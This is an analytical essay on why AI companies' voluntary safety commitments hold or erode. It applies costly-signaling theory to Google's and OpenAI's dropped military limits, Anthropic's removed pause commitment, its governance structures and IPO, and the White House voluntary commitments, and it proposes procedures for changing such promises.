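The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has less reason to think a threat will drive it off. This works only if the enemy sees the fire before deciding whether to attack and the army cannot quickly rebuild the bridge. A company can nearly always retreat from a public promise, but doing so may harm it.

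*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a commitment believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they back down. Fearon's main example of such a penalty is an audience cost, which a leader's own public imposes for failing to follow through. A company's audience includes its employees, customers and investors.

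The difference matters when the company is tempted to break its word. Let *k* be what it has already spent on the promise, *v* the value it places on keeping it, *g* the gain from breaking it and *p* the audience cost. Keeping the promise is worth *v* − *k*, and breaking it is worth *g* − *p* − *k*. The company therefore keeps its promise when

*v* + *p* > *g*

The sunk cost *k* is the same whether a company keeps its promise or breaks it, so past spending gives the company no reason to keep it. The spending can still be evidence about *v*. Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a company that intends to keep its promise, but only 30 to one that would break it at the first good offer and lose the trust it had gained. Only the sincere company would spend 40 to be believed. The audience cost does give a company a reason to keep its promise, and it is part of *D*, the earlier model's term for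 the trust a company loses by complying.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost by classifying costs according to when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. The examples here apply Quek's categories to an AI company.

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays now | Sunk cost: building a monitoring system | Reducible cost: a deposit it recovers by keeping its word |
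| Company pays later | Installment cost: a safety team's future salaries | Tied hands: customers who leave if it breaks its word |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when the cost was low. A small safety budget may therefore not convince anyone.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this makes war more likely. A company faces a similar trade-off. A public promise may discourage officials from pressuring the company, but if they do so anyway, it can no longer give way quietly.

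Hand-tying can also weaken over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that the gain from breaking a promise may come to exceed a penalty that seemed large at the start, and that the people in charge may change or come to want different things. In the notation above, *g* rises or *v* falls. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Investors may be just as willing to forgive a company that breaks a commitment and seems to benefit.

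### The military limits that Google and OpenAI dropped

Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage program, became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build weapons, meaning technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

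Google's pledge cost it fairly little at the time. According to internal emails leaked in 2018, executives hoped Maven would eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the company's revenue. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its principles, but also lacked the government certifications for part of the work. Losing scarce AI researchers probably worried managers more than losing the sales.

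Both sides of that calculation then changed. In December 2022, Google and three rivals won places in a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, so employees who protested now risked their jobs. On February 4, 2025, it replaced its list of ruled-out uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

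Employees can therefore enforce a promise while they are hard to replace and willing to leave, but their leverage can fade long before the promise is tested. Google still showed some restraint after removing its pledge. A year later, it conducted the internal ethics review that preceded its withdrawal from the drone swarm contest.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name until January 10, 2024, when OpenAI rewrote the policy and removed the ban without drawing attention to the change. The Intercept noticed within days. The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and mentioned its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril on defenses against drones, and by mid-2025 it had its own Pentagon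 agreement.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for changing its ban on all military use, which would have ruled out harmless work such as securing software. But it made the change in a way that customers and employees were unlikely to notice, so they were less able to penalize the company for it. Someone therefore needs to monitor the web pages where companies can edit their promises.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

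Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of conditional rules. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not provide them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with a comment by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

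Anthropic loosened the commitment in stages. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let the company relax its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended the policy again so that its next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to its online version history (Anthropic 2026). The company began applying that standard the same month.

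Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved protection against theft by the most capable governments into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

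Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

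Critics called this a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled in comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Another objection in that discussion was that a company that can change its policy whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the policy made the conditions clear, and that Anthropic could always revise them.

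Anthropic had the formal right to revise the policy, so only the expected reaction to breaking the promise kept it in place. Anthropic evidently judged that reaction bearable. But the promise had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with getting several departments to work together on protection against jailbreaks, which he thinks Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved. He led the policy's rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not neutral, though here he is praising the version he replaced.

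### Competition and coercion

| Promise | Outcome | Known government threat | Main cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Dropped, January 2024 | None | Military sales |
| Google's weapons pledge | Dropped, February 2025 | None | Military sales |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Dropped, February 24, 2026 | None | Falling behind rivals |
| Anthropic's two contract exclusions | Kept, February 26, 2026 | Blacklisting | Billions in revenue, by its own estimate |

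Competition and the prospect of new business seem to have ended more of these safety commitments than threats did. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that the industry already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules.

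The government may have influenced Google indirectly. Google removed its pledge two weeks after President Trump returned to office, while the Justice Department was asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google had reason to want good relations with the new administration, but there is no public evidence that any official asked for the change.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the policy containing the commitment deals with catastrophic risks, whereas the Pentagon objected to restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. Two days after the ultimatum, the company publicly refused to drop those restrictions.

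The same managers therefore gave way to competition and resisted a government threat in a single week. One reason may be that Anthropic could keep its contract exclusions by declining to sign and carry on with the rest of its business, whereas a pause would have stopped its main work while its rivals continued. The harm from a pause would also have grown every month.

A company also has fewer remedies against competition than against a government. It can ask a judge to block a government's punishment, and a public threat attracts allies. But no court will order a rival to slow down, and a company that falls behind has no single opponent for its supporters to condemn. Independent courts and available allies, the conditions that best explain resistance to governments, therefore give little protection against competition. Four promises are too few to establish this as a rule, but even companies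 that no government has threatened have reason to doubt that their own commitments will last.

### Contracts, technical limits and statutes

A contract term holds only while the other party is willing to accept it. Anthropic's exclusions bound the Pentagon until the Pentagon demanded a new contract. Contracts could protect safety commitments better if they also bound the company, for instance by giving a customer or an independent body the right to sue if the company weakened a safeguard. None of the dropped promises gave an outsider that right.

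Technical limits come closer to Schelling's burned bridge, because a company cannot hand over what it is unable to produce. But a government can order the company to change the design, as Apple found with encryption. The company can also make that change voluntarily, so a technical limit mostly delays the effect of outside pressure and does little if management changes its mind.

A statute takes the decision away from the company and can bind its rivals too, which would address the competitive problem that Anthropic described. However, the first laws in this area leave companies a lot of discretion. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer may weaken its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

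Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder than it has for stronger regulation. Their criticism is fair, but a legislature can also repeal a limit or require a company to do what it had refused to do, so a company that wants protection from both its rivals and its government can't rely on legislation alone.

### Public benefit status and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

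Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated mission, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Without this status, stockholders could argue more strongly that directors should not give up profit for safety.

Public benefit corporation status protects managers who keep a costly safety commitment, but does little to stop others from abandoning one. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance profit with public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance the two, so members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm cannot.

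Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill part of this gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares, held by the Trust, that lets trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

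The Trust did not stop Anthropic from ending its commitment to pause, and may have agreed with the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees have no separate veto over the text. But Anthropic needs their approval for a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave them the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

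These powers are useful, but how useful depends on who the trustees are and whether anyone can overrule them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the founders will largely run the company through a special share of their own, and that together with employees they can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one focused on AI safety. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, fits that description, since Anthropic emphasized his experience of economic disruption.

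Founder control helps protect the commitment during a dispute with the government, because outside investors cannot easily replace managers who refuse a demand. But it also makes the commitment depend on the founders' views, which raises Patell and Guest's second problem, that the people in charge may come to want something else.

### Customers, revenue and the share offering

Customers can reward a company for a promise, but they may not care about the promise that matters most. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store within about a week of Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Many new users admired the company's stand against the Pentagon on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dropping the pause commitment arguably had larger consequences for safety, but it evidently did not put them off. Surveillance and weapons are easier to understand than the conditions for pausing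 an AI company's research.

Varied revenue helps a company withstand the loss of one customer, as it helped Anthropic when it lost the Pentagon, but it does not help much if the company has large fixed obligations. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, so it needs revenue to keep growing, and a long pause would be very expensive.

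Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that trading began on November 19. Now that the company is listed, employees can see what a safety decision does to the value of their shares. An official's public threat can also move the share price within minutes, which may make threats more effective even if a court later blocks them. But a listed company must tell investors about major risks, so officials would find it harder to keep a serious dispute private.

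Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed the Pentagon dispute as another risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings give the company some legal protection if safety measures later reduce its profits, because investors cannot easily complain that they did not know. They do not commit the company to any particular safety measure. Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, and as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research.

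Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. Even if they did, the company still reached a value of about $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

The day before trading began, critics published what they called the MisAnthropic Statement. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces the statement's charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the organizers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. The signers included Nobel and Turing Award winners, but also Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, so they cannot all have wanted Anthropic to pause.

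The statement is an audience cost of the kind Fearon described, but it came too late and from the wrong audience to change much. Anthropic had dropped the commitment nine months earlier. Safety researchers and other public figures objected most, while the investors who could have hurt the company financially bought its shares. The loss of trust could still matter if it makes researchers less willing to work there.

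### Joint commitments

If rivals make the same promise, none of them falls behind the others by keeping it, much as with a united refusal in the earlier model. But each company must be able to see that the others are keeping it too.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will hold back until its own safety matches theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one capable rival has weak or unknown safeguards, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety is probably greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

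The best evidence on joint promises comes from the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders to report flaws. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

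The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%, while Apple, which had signed last, scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only 17%.

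A company can score low despite keeping its promise if it doesn't publish the evidence, which is a real possibility for security measures. Some high scores also mean little. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labeling AI-generated media. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the group publishes guidance and helps companies share information. But its six members were also among the largest developers, with more money for safety work and more public attention. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's business and require public proof. Their study did not test whether companies would keep a promise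 under a government threat, or even whether the promises had changed their behavior.

### When a promise should change

Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can make AI less safe. Companies write them before they know what future models will be like, and may end up focusing on the wrong problem. He worries, for example, that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of its models took attention away from more ordinary security work. Rigid rules can also distort judgment, because staff have a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if concluding otherwise would force the company to stop.

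Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy negatively but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Mowshowitz also thinks that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when the decision is right, because people relied on the promise. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should still be accountable for making it.

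These views are compatible. A company should be able to correct a mistaken promise, but it should find it costly to drop a sound one merely because breaking it has become more profitable. The difficulty is that managers can describe either change as a correction, and they may sincerely believe it. A good procedure would therefore take some of the judgment out of their hands:

- **Grounds stated in advance.** The company would list the kinds of evidence that justify a weaker rule, so that it could not invent a reason when the rule became expensive.
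- **Independent approval.** People with no financial stake in the company would have a veto over weaker rules, which the Trust currently lacks.
- **A public comparison.** The company would publish the old and new rules side by side, with its reasons and any dissent.
- **A waiting period.** Stronger rules could take effect immediately, but weaker ones only after several months.

Anthropic already publishes its changes and keeps the old versions online. But it only promises to publish changes by the date a new version takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

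The waiting period would also help against coercion. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions. If the company had been legally unable to weaken them for six months, it could not have met his deadline, and he would have known this before he set it. He might have punished Anthropic anyway, or demanded that it begin the waiting period. But the company would have had time to go to court before it had to decide.
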